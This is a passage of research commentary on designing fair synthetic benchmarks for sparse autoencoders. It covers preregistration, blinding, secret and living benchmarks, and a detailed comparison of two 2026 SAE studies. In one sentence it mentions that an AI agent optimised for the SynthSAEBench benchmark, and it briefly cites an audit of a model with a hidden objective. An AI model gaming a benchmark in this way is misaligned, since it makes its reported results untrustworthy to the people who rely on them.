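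The main weakness of registering a simulation protocol is that simulations, unlike clinical trials, are easy to repeat. A researcher can try generators until one gives the desired result and only then write the protocol. Siepe and colleagues acknowledge that dates are hard to verify and can be faked. One remedy is to take the random seed from a future event, such as a lottery draw, which shows that the reported run took place after registration and prevents researchers from searching for a favorable seed. But with enough repetitions the seed hardly affects the results, so a researcher who has already tried the generator with other seeds can roughly predict them.

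Maziarz (2026) argues more generally, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, that preregistration changes neither scientists' incentives nor the fragility of their results. In a planted benchmark, authors can honestly register a generator that favors their own method, and the comparison will still be unfair. Registered Reports address the incentives more directly. A journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so authors no longer need their method to win in order to publish.

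### Disclosed pilots and blinded analysis

Nobody can foresee every problem in a simulation, so researchers usually need a pilot run. Pawel and colleagues recommend disclosing its results and any changes they prompted in a new dated version of the protocol. Siepe and colleagues similarly reported a change in their own example study, where they increased the number of repetitions because the registered number might have left too much uncertainty.

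For a sparse autoencoder (SAE) benchmark, the pilot record should list every generator and method setting the builders tried, including those they abandoned. The main study should use new seeds, because the old ones would reproduce the pilot's draws. Keeping this record takes little work, but it depends on the builders' honesty, since nobody can detect a pilot they leave out.

Pawel and colleagues suggest blinding the analysis by shuffling the method labels, so that the analyst sees only codes such as A to E until the analysis is complete. An analyst who doesn't know which code belongs to the favoured method cannot choose an exclusion rule or a way of averaging because it helps that method. Blinding also makes late changes to the analysis easier to defend. It takes little more than a short script and a person to keep the key, and particle physicists use it routinely.

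But blinding comes too late to affect the choice of generator or competitors, and the analyst may recognize the methods from their results. On SynthSAEBench, anyone who knows the field would recognize the design with the best reconstruction and poor feature recovery as Matching Pursuit. The analyst can reduce this problem by writing the analysis code on made-up scores before seeing the real ones. Even then, an analyst can favour a clear winner without knowing which method it is, because researchers may also hope for an exciting result, as Nießl and colleagues point out.

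### Separate teams and rival teams

In a stronger form of blinding, different people generate and analyse the data. *A Blind and Independent Benchmark Study for Detecting Differentially Methylated Regions* (Kreutz et al., 2020) tested methods for finding stretches of plant DNA whose methylation differs. One research group simulated the data and an independent group analysed them.

In an SAE benchmark, the group that plants the features would share the activations but withhold the planted directions, the true L0 and the shape of the hierarchy. The group that searches for the features would return trained SAEs for scoring. This separation would prevent the searchers from tuning a method to the ground truth and the planters from adjusting the methods. The study by Marks and colleagues of a language model with a hidden objective used a similar separation, in which the auditors did not know the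 objective.

This arrangement needs a second team and a clear agreement on what information to pass on. It fails if the generating group has a favourite method and plants data that suit it. Two independent groups may also share an assumption, such as that all features are directions, in which case neither will think of testing the methods on anything else.

The inventors of rival methods can also design the study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. They agree on the generators, settings and measures before anyone runs the comparison. This protects each method from being used badly by people who don't know it well, and makes it harder for one team to choose all the data. In the dispute over Matching Pursuit SAEs, for example, the two sides could have agreed beforehand whether the method should stop early and how long to train the Matryoshka SAE.

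Such negotiations take time, and one side may refuse to take part. The inventors may also agree to leave out conditions in which all their methods do badly. Simple baselines usually have no inventor in the negotiations, so someone without a method in the comparison should represent them.

### Secret generators

Organizers can also keep the test data secret until everyone has submitted a method. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, entrants submit their predictions before they can see the measured structures. Bartoš and colleagues credit such standardized benchmarks with encouraging breakthroughs like AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

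For a planted benchmark, the organizers could publish some practice generators, collect each method's final code and then run it on generators that no entrant has seen. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret files at the start, so that entrants could later check that the organizers had not replaced a generator after seeing the submissions. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file alters it.

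Keeping the generator secret stops entrants from tuning their methods to the test, even unintentionally. It also makes it much less of a concern that entrants might write a protocol after seeing the results, because they have no results to see. But the organizers have to run everyone's code, and outsiders can't check the generator for errors beforehand. Once the organizers publish a generator, they need a new one for the next round.

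Repeated submissions weaken the protection that this separation provides. Suppose a team submits ten equally good variants of its method, and chance gives their F1 scores a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten will score about 0.03 above its true F1 on average. The organizers should therefore limit the number of entries. They also should not enter their own methods.

### Living synthetic benchmarks

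These arrangements protect a single study, but researchers also need results they can compare across studies. Suppose one paper compares a new method B with method A on two generators, and a second paper compares a new method C with A on only one of them. Readers cannot tell whether B or C is better overall, and each method's inventors chose its tests.

In October 2025, Bartoš and colleagues proposed living synthetic benchmarks to solve both problems, and they revised the proposal in October 2026. The builders first review the literature and collect its methods, generators and measures. They check that the generators do what their authors intended, run every method on every generator and publish the results. From then on, new parts arrive separately:

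- The inventors of a new method run it on all the existing generators and upload its results. They reuse the stored results for the other methods, so they have no chance to tune those badly.
- The authors of a new generator run all the existing methods on it. Reviewers scrutinize the generator as carefully as they would a new method.
- The authors of a new measure calculate it from the stored output of every method.

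Inventors can still publish their own small simulation to show that an idea works, but they no longer have to design the test that ranks their method against others.

Bartoš and colleagues want the benchmark to rule out poor methods and help users choose among the rest, rather than name a single best method. Users can look up the conditions that match what they can observe about their data, then check whether a method still performs well as the properties they cannot observe vary. For instance, someone studying a language model knows how many dimensions its activations have but not how its features are arranged.

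An overall ranking depends on how the benchmark weights its parts. If three sets of generators have 10 conditions each and a fourth has 90, averaging over all conditions gives the fourth set 75% of the weight. Averaging over sets gives it 25%, but then someone can gain influence by adding several similar sets.

The benchmark also needs maintainers. A central team can check submissions and prevent fabricated results, but everyone then depends on that team's competence and impartiality. Bartoš and colleagues suggest hosting the benchmark on a public platform such as GitHub, where maintainers rerun a random sample of each submission. If the maintainers stop or lose the field's trust, others can copy the benchmark and continue it.

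### The prototype on publication bias

Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype of a shared benchmark for methods that correct meta-analyses for publication bias. Studies with statistically significant results are more likely to be published, so pooling published studies can exaggerate an effect. The field was ready for a shared benchmark, since its first methods are more than 40 years old. Bartoš and colleagues list 25 major simulation studies, most of which covered only some of the methods and used different data generators.

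The prototype contains the data generators from four earlier simulation studies, which *Using Monte Carlo experiments to select meta‐analytic estimators* had already brought together. It also includes the methods that paper compared, updated to current practice, and two newer ones, p-uniform* and WILS. The researchers generated the data again, reran every method and stored the data and results in a public archive. A software package lets others download these files, submit a new method and update the results website.

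Running the new methods on all four sets of generators exposed their problems. The p-uniform* method did consistently well on two sets but behaved erratically on the other two, where some datasets contained few or no non-significant studies. WILS was average at estimating effects and poor at producing confidence intervals.

The prototype also added measures, including the positive likelihood ratio:

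positive likelihood ratio = (share of significant results when there is an effect) / (share of significant results when there is none).

If a method finds an effect in 90% of datasets that contain one and in 60% of those that do not, the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate is only 1.5. A significant result is then weak evidence of an effect. All the methods had low ratios on average except RoBMA, which Bartoš co-invented.

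He discloses this link and notes that other researchers developed all the generators, which guards against a generator built to suit RoBMA. However, his team chose which measures to add, and RoBMA stood out on one of them, the likelihood ratio. That measure is established and sensible here, but the case shows why it helps if new measures also come from people without a method in the comparison.

### What interpretability would need

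Researchers could start a living benchmark for SAEs with existing generators, such as the small trees of Bussmann and colleagues and of Costa and colleagues, the 3,200 features of Korznikov and colleagues, and SynthSAEBench. The groups that built these had different aims and favoured different methods. Running every SAE design on all the generators would put Matching Pursuit's good and bad results side by side.

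The benchmark would need fixed version numbers for its generators and methods, because even a small change in code can alter a score. The generators are easy to store. The 16,384 directions of SynthSAEBench take up about 50 megabytes at standard precision, while a million of its activations would take about 3 gigabytes. It makes sense to store the directions, code and seeds, plus a small sample of activations so that users can check that their copy of the generator works.

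Contributors would also have to share the weights of their trained SAEs. An SAE with 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions takes up about 25 megabytes, so 800 of them would take up about 20 gigabytes. *CE-Bench* (2025) benefited from such sharing. It tested a new interpretability measure on 48 publicly released SAEs that already had SAEBench scores, so it could compare the two benchmarks on the same SAEs without having to train any.

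The computing time required depends on what a contributor adds. The table uses the earlier example of 32 generators, five SAE designs and five training seeds, with 20 minutes per training run.

| Addition | Training runs | Time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| A new SAE design | 32 generators × 5 seeds = 160 | 53 hours |
| A new generator | 5 designs × 5 seeds = 25 | 8 hours |
| A new measure | None, because it uses the stored SAEs | Scoring time only |

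The middle row requires more computation as the number of designs grows, and a small group may not have enough computing power for it. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that journals or scientific societies could provide computing resources. A new generator could also start with a rough estimate from fewer repetitions. For circuits, training the planted networks takes the most computation, but researchers need to do this only once if they share the weights.

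### Overfitting, maturity and early work

A public benchmark encourages people to optimize for it, as the AI agent did on SynthSAEBench. Bartoš and colleagues warn that developers may tune methods to do well on a combined score. Regularly adding new generators helps, especially if the benchmark separately reports each method's results on generators that appeared after its release, because the method's inventors cannot have tuned it to those. A secret set of generators would provide a further check.

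A second objection is that a shared benchmark can fix a field's tasks too early. Bartoš and colleagues agree that a field needs some maturity first, with at least two methods, one generator, and one measure. Research on SAEs easily meets this standard, although researchers still disagree about whether a latent that mixes two features is an error. A benchmark can accommodate that disagreement by reporting several measures. Parameter decomposition is less ready, because one research group changed its mind about the correct answer for one of its main test networks.

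Strict rules could also slow down early exploratory work, which Lange and colleagues consider crucial to progress. A researcher with a new idea needs to change the generator freely, so Siepe and colleagues think requiring preregistration at this stage could be unreasonable. The template's developers say much the same in *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template*, published by the Center for Open Science, whose archive now offers the template. In *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of mature methods generally benefit more from preregistration than first tests of new ones.

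The same distinction applies to interpretability. The inventors of a new SAE can test it on a toy model without a protocol, as long as they call the test exploratory. A study meant to help users choose an SAE should have a protocol, and preferably generators written by people who did not invent any of the SAEs being compared.

### Evidence that these arrangements work

There appears to be no controlled evidence that any of these arrangements reduces bias in simulation studies. The evidence for preregistration comes from other fields. *Preregistration and Transparency*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2015 study by Kaplan and Irvin, which found that the share of clinical trials with significant results fell substantially after trials had to register their main outcome in advance. The study compared earlier and later trials, so other changes in medical research may have contributed to the drop.

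Pawel and colleagues doubt that simulation studies would benefit as much from preregistration, because researchers can easily run the simulations before registering. They still recommend protocols for transparency. Their AINET experiment shows that a protocol can expose a biased comparison, but it doesn't show how often protocols prevent one.

The evidence for handing the comparison to other people is somewhat better, though indirect. In the study by Buchka and colleagues, newer methods won less often when people who had developed neither method ran the comparison. This suggests it matters who runs a comparison. The study does not show how much of the difference came from the developers' stake in the result, or whether blinding or a secret generator would remove it.

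A living benchmark could help answer these questions by letting researchers compare each method's rank in its inventors' own paper with its rank on generators that other people added later. If ranks dropped less for methods whose first comparison followed a registered protocol, that would be some evidence that protocols help, although careful researchers may also be more likely to register one.

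## Two benchmarks of 2026 that judge the same methods differently

In February 2026, two groups published tests of SAEs on planted features. Korznikov and colleagues found that BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features in their more realistic setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the same three designs recovered features imperfectly but usefully, and that the Matryoshka SAE did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. The studies differ in every part of ADEMP, so the disagreement could have several explanations.

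### The two designs side by side

Korznikov and colleagues wanted to know whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has also found the features. One clear failure is enough to answer that question, so a single generator may be enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted to compare SAE designs and diagnose their faults, which requires a wider range of conditions and competing methods.

| Part | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
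|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Features active per input | 20 | 34 |
| How often a feature is on | 0.625% for all, or from 0.0003% to 6.3% | From 0.05% to 40% |
| Dependence between features | None | Trees with exclusive siblings, plus weak correlations |
| Latents in the SAE | 3,200, as many as there are features | 4,096, a quarter of the number of features |
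| L0 of the SAE | 20 | 15 to 45 |
| Designs | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Matching Pursuit |
| Scoring rule | Share of planted features with a latent at a similarity of 0.8 or more | MCC over 4,096 pairs, and F1 averaged over latents |

Some of these choices should have made the first test easier, since its features were independent and each could have its own latent. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic dependence would be unlikely to improve the SAEs' results, since the SAEs already fail without it. But other choices made the first test harder.

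One difference between the benchmarks is the number of rare features. In the variable-frequency setting of Korznikov and colleagues, about half of the planted features are rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench, and the rarest are on for about 3 inputs in a million. Korznikov and colleagues don't give the number of training samples in their description of the experiment, but in 100 million samples, their rarest features would appear only about 300 times. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 200 million samples, in which their rarest features should appear about 100,000 times.

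### How crowded the features are

Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least 32 latents per dimension. But matching this ratio does not reproduce the crowding in a real model, because the overlap between random directions depends mainly on the number of dimensions. The formula √(2 ln N / D) gives a largest overlap of about 0.40 for their features and 0.16 for SynthSAEBench.

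A second measure also takes into account how many features are active at once:

crowding = L0 × ln(N / L0) / D.

The numerator reflects how hard it is to identify which features are on. In compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that studies this problem, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to it. The results are

20 × ln(3,200 / 20) / 100 ≈ 1.0 for Korznikov and colleagues

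34 × ln(16,384 / 34) / 768 ≈ 0.27 for SynthSAEBench.

A third measure is the random reading that the active features produce along the direction of an absent one. Its standard deviation is about √(L0/D) times the strength of a typical feature, or 0.45 in the first study and 0.21 in the second. If the readings are roughly normal, about 40 absent features per input look at least as strong as a typical active one in the first study, although only 20 features are active. In SynthSAEBench, an absent feature looks that strong only about once in 60 inputs. An SAE can learn a better encoder than this simple reading, but its task is still much harder in the first study.

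The table applies the same formulas to Gemma-2-2B, on which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents. The calculations assume random directions and 160 active features, and they use two possible values for the total number of features, which is unknown.

| | Largest overlap | Crowding | Absent features that look active, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, synthetic data | 0.40 | 1.0 | 40 |
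| SynthSAEBench | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features | 0.10 | 0.43 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B with a billion features | 0.13 | 1.1 | 73,000 |

If Gemma-2-2B has about as many features as those SAEs have latents, SynthSAEBench matches it more closely on all three measures. If it has a billion features, SynthSAEBench is still closer on overlap, the measure Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to justify their setting, but the other study is closer on crowding. The last two columns are calculated as if all features were equally common, so they overstate the difficulty when most features are very rare. Nobody can say which generator is more realistic without knowing how many features a real model has and how often they occur.

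### The design that succeeded

Crowding alone cannot explain the failures, because one SAE design succeeded on the same data. The table shows the share of planted features that each SAE recovered in the study by Korznikov and colleagues.

| Design | All features equally common | Frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

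The task with equal frequencies was therefore hard but not impossible. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while TopK recovered nearly all of them, which is strange because the two methods are similar. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. That should suit these data, in which the number of active features also varies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

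Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler mechanism may be more stable in this setting. If so, the other designs may have failed because of how they trained, and a different learning rate or longer training might help. The published results do not test this. They also cover only directions, so they don't show whether the TopK SAE could detect which features were active.

The first version of the paper dismisses TopK's success as an artifact of the simplified data because partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But the same paper argues elsewhere that those scores may not reflect what an SAE has learned, so they are weak evidence that TopK fails on real models.

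A third group found some evidence that TopK SAEs learn stable features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how well the directions from separate training runs agree and reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, although two runs can agree on the wrong directions.

### How the competitors shaped the headline

The first version of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues put BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the main text and the other two designs in an appendix. Its abstract said that SAEs "recover only 9% of true features" and "fail at their core task". The main text added that SAEs fail even in the simplest setting, with equal frequencies. However, the appendix reported TopK's 99.9% in that setting.

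In the abstract they later published with the International Conference on Machine Learning, Korznikov and colleagues specify that the recovery rate of 7–9% applies to three out of four architectures. They had first concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, but in the later abstract they conclude that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have done so. The synthetic results support the later conclusion much better, because it requires only that good reconstruction and poor recovery can occur together.

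The same numbers could have led to a different headline with a different set of competitors. With only BatchTopK and JumpReLU as competitors, the best result is 9%. Adding the Matryoshka SAE leaves it at 9%, but adding TopK raises it to 43%. A paper that tested only TopK could have reported near-perfect recovery when frequencies were equal.

Worse reconstruction is a poor reason to leave a design out of a test of feature recovery, because both studies of 2026 found that better reconstruction can come with worse recovery. It may still be why TopK was put in the appendix. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had introduced BatchTopK as an improvement on TopK, and reported in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that the new design consistently reconstructed activations better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK at all, so their result that the Matryoshka SAE is best applies only to the five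 designs they tested.

### What the scores count

The 9% recovery rate counts every planted feature equally, however rare it is. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The frequencies of the planted features follow a known distribution, so we can estimate how the same SAEs would score under other rules. The table is calculated as if the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, so its last two rows are upper limits.

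| What the score counts | BatchTopK | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,200 features | 9% | 43% |
| The 800 most common features | 37% | 100% |
| All occurrences of features | 60% | 99% |

The 800 most common features are a quarter of the total, the same share that a SynthSAEBench SAE has room for. BatchTopK still misses most of these 800, so the scoring rule explains only part of its low result. TopK, however, looks either mediocre or excellent depending on the rule.

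A perfect SAE would also score differently under the two rules. With 4,096 latents, it would have an MCC of 1 on SynthSAEBench but recover only about 25% of the features under Korznikov and colleagues' rule.

The threshold also matters. If every latent has a similarity of 0.79 to its feature, no feature passes the threshold of 0.8. If half of the similarities are 1 and the other half are 0.58, the average is still 0.79, but half of the features pass. The MCC scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* therefore can't be converted into recovery rates.

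### Different rankings on the same generator

A later version of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues also tests their four designs on SynthSAEBench. This removes the difference in generators, but the results still disagree with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The scores below are the average similarity between planted features and their closest latents.

| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
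| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The Matryoshka SAE came last in this test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues interpret the results as confirming their findings. TopK did lead here, as it had on data from their own generator, but the scores are hard to interpret because the appendix does not state the width of the SAEs.

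An SAE with 4,096 latents that perfectly matched the 4,096 most common directions would score only about 0.35 if the average runs over all 16,384 features. The other 12,288 features would have no latent of their own, and their closest match would have a similarity of about 0.13. At that width, the Matryoshka SAE's 0.309 would be close to the 0.35 of a perfect match.

But TopK's scores of 0.644 and 0.825 are too high for that reading. A latent can have a similarity of 1 with one feature, or of 0.5 with each of four features at right angles to one another. If 16,384 such features share 4,096 latents, the average is therefore at most 0.5, or slightly more if the features overlap a little. Either the SAEs had many more than 4,096 latents, or the average was over latents instead of features. In both cases, the scores are not comparable with the published MCC.

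The L0 settings are another difference. An SAE with room for every feature had too few active latents at an L0 of 20 and too many at 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had shown in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features because this improves its reconstruction. All four designs scored higher at 100, but the score is based on directions, so it does not penalize latents for firing too often.

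The two teams also used different versions of the Matryoshka SAE. On their own data, Korznikov and colleagues put half of the latents in the first group. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put 128 of 4,096 there, or about 3%, and added their own training term to revive inactive latents. If Korznikov and colleagues kept their group sizes on SynthSAEBench, as their appendix implies, training put much less pressure on their version to learn the most general features first.

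### What each group had at stake

Korznikov and colleagues proposed their own SAE design, OrtSAE, in 2025. A finding that popular designs fail could increase interest in a new one, but they did not enter OrtSAE in the comparison or use the results to promote it. They do promote a set of partly random controls for evaluating SAEs, and the case for those controls is stronger if existing scores are misleading. However, they also published the TopK result that weakened their original headline claim, later narrowed that claim, and ran their designs on the other group's benchmark.

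Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not invent any of the designs they compared either. But their generator includes hierarchy and correlation, which earlier papers by one or both of them had shown to harm SAEs, so it favours designs that address those problems. Chanin also helps develop SAELens, the library that SynthSAEBench extends. The two argue for continued work on SAE designs, and a benchmark on which SAEs do fairly well but could improve supports that argument. However, every SAE design they tested did worse than classifiers trained with labels. Chanin's later audit cites the critical results of Korznikov and colleagues and describes its approach as complementary.

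Neither group was therefore evaluating its own method, and there is no sign that either chose its settings to get a particular ranking. Both benchmarks fall short of a neutral comparison mainly because the groups left important choices unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues give a reason for using 32 features per dimension but not for using only 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give no reason for leaving out TopK.

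### An experiment to settle the disagreement

The easiest step is for the groups to exchange their trained SynthSAEBench SAEs and score all of them with both rules, which requires no new training. If the Matryoshka SAE from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scores well under both rules and the other group's version scores badly under both, the difference comes from how the groups built or trained it.

The next step is to swap parts between the two studies, as Nießl and colleagues did with methods for cancer and genetic data. Both groups would agree to test the same SAEs, namely the standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matching Pursuit SAEs and both versions of the Matryoshka SAE. They would start from the variable-frequency setting of Korznikov and colleagues and change one part at a time.

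| What to swap | If the results change | If they stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The low recovery depends on the data, so it applies only to models with similar crowding and frequencies | The SAEs have a more general problem, as the first version of the paper claimed |
| Width: as many latents as features, or a quarter as many | Part of the disagreement comes from the shortage of latents; a Matryoshka lead only in narrow SAEs would mean that the design is good at choosing which features to keep | Width does not explain the disagreement |
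| Training budget: the original length, or four times as long | If BatchTopK catches up with TopK, the 9% mostly reflects unfinished training | TopK has a real advantage on these data, or the other designs need different settings such as another learning rate |
| Scoring rule | If the order of the designs changes, the groups disagree about what an SAE should recover, and more data cannot settle that | The disagreement concerns the methods themselves |

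Swapping the generator changes several things at once, so a large effect would need further tests to explain it. Increasing the dimensions from 100 to about 370 would give Korznikov and colleagues' data the same crowding as SynthSAEBench, 0.27, without changing anything else. If BatchTopK then recovered most of the features, crowding would be the main cause. If it still recovered about 9%, the researchers could next make the rarest features more common, and then add the trees. The reverse test has been partly run on the 256-dimension version of SynthSAEBench, where crowding is about 0.82, but it did not include TopK.

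To detect interactions as well, the groups would need to test every combination of two generators, two widths and two training budgets. With seven SAEs and five seeds each, that would take 8 × 7 × 5 = 280 training runs. At 20 minutes per run, the total is about 93 hours on one graphics processor, though the wider SAEs and longer training would add to this. Comparing the two scoring rules would add no training runs, because the researchers can apply both to the same trained SAEs.
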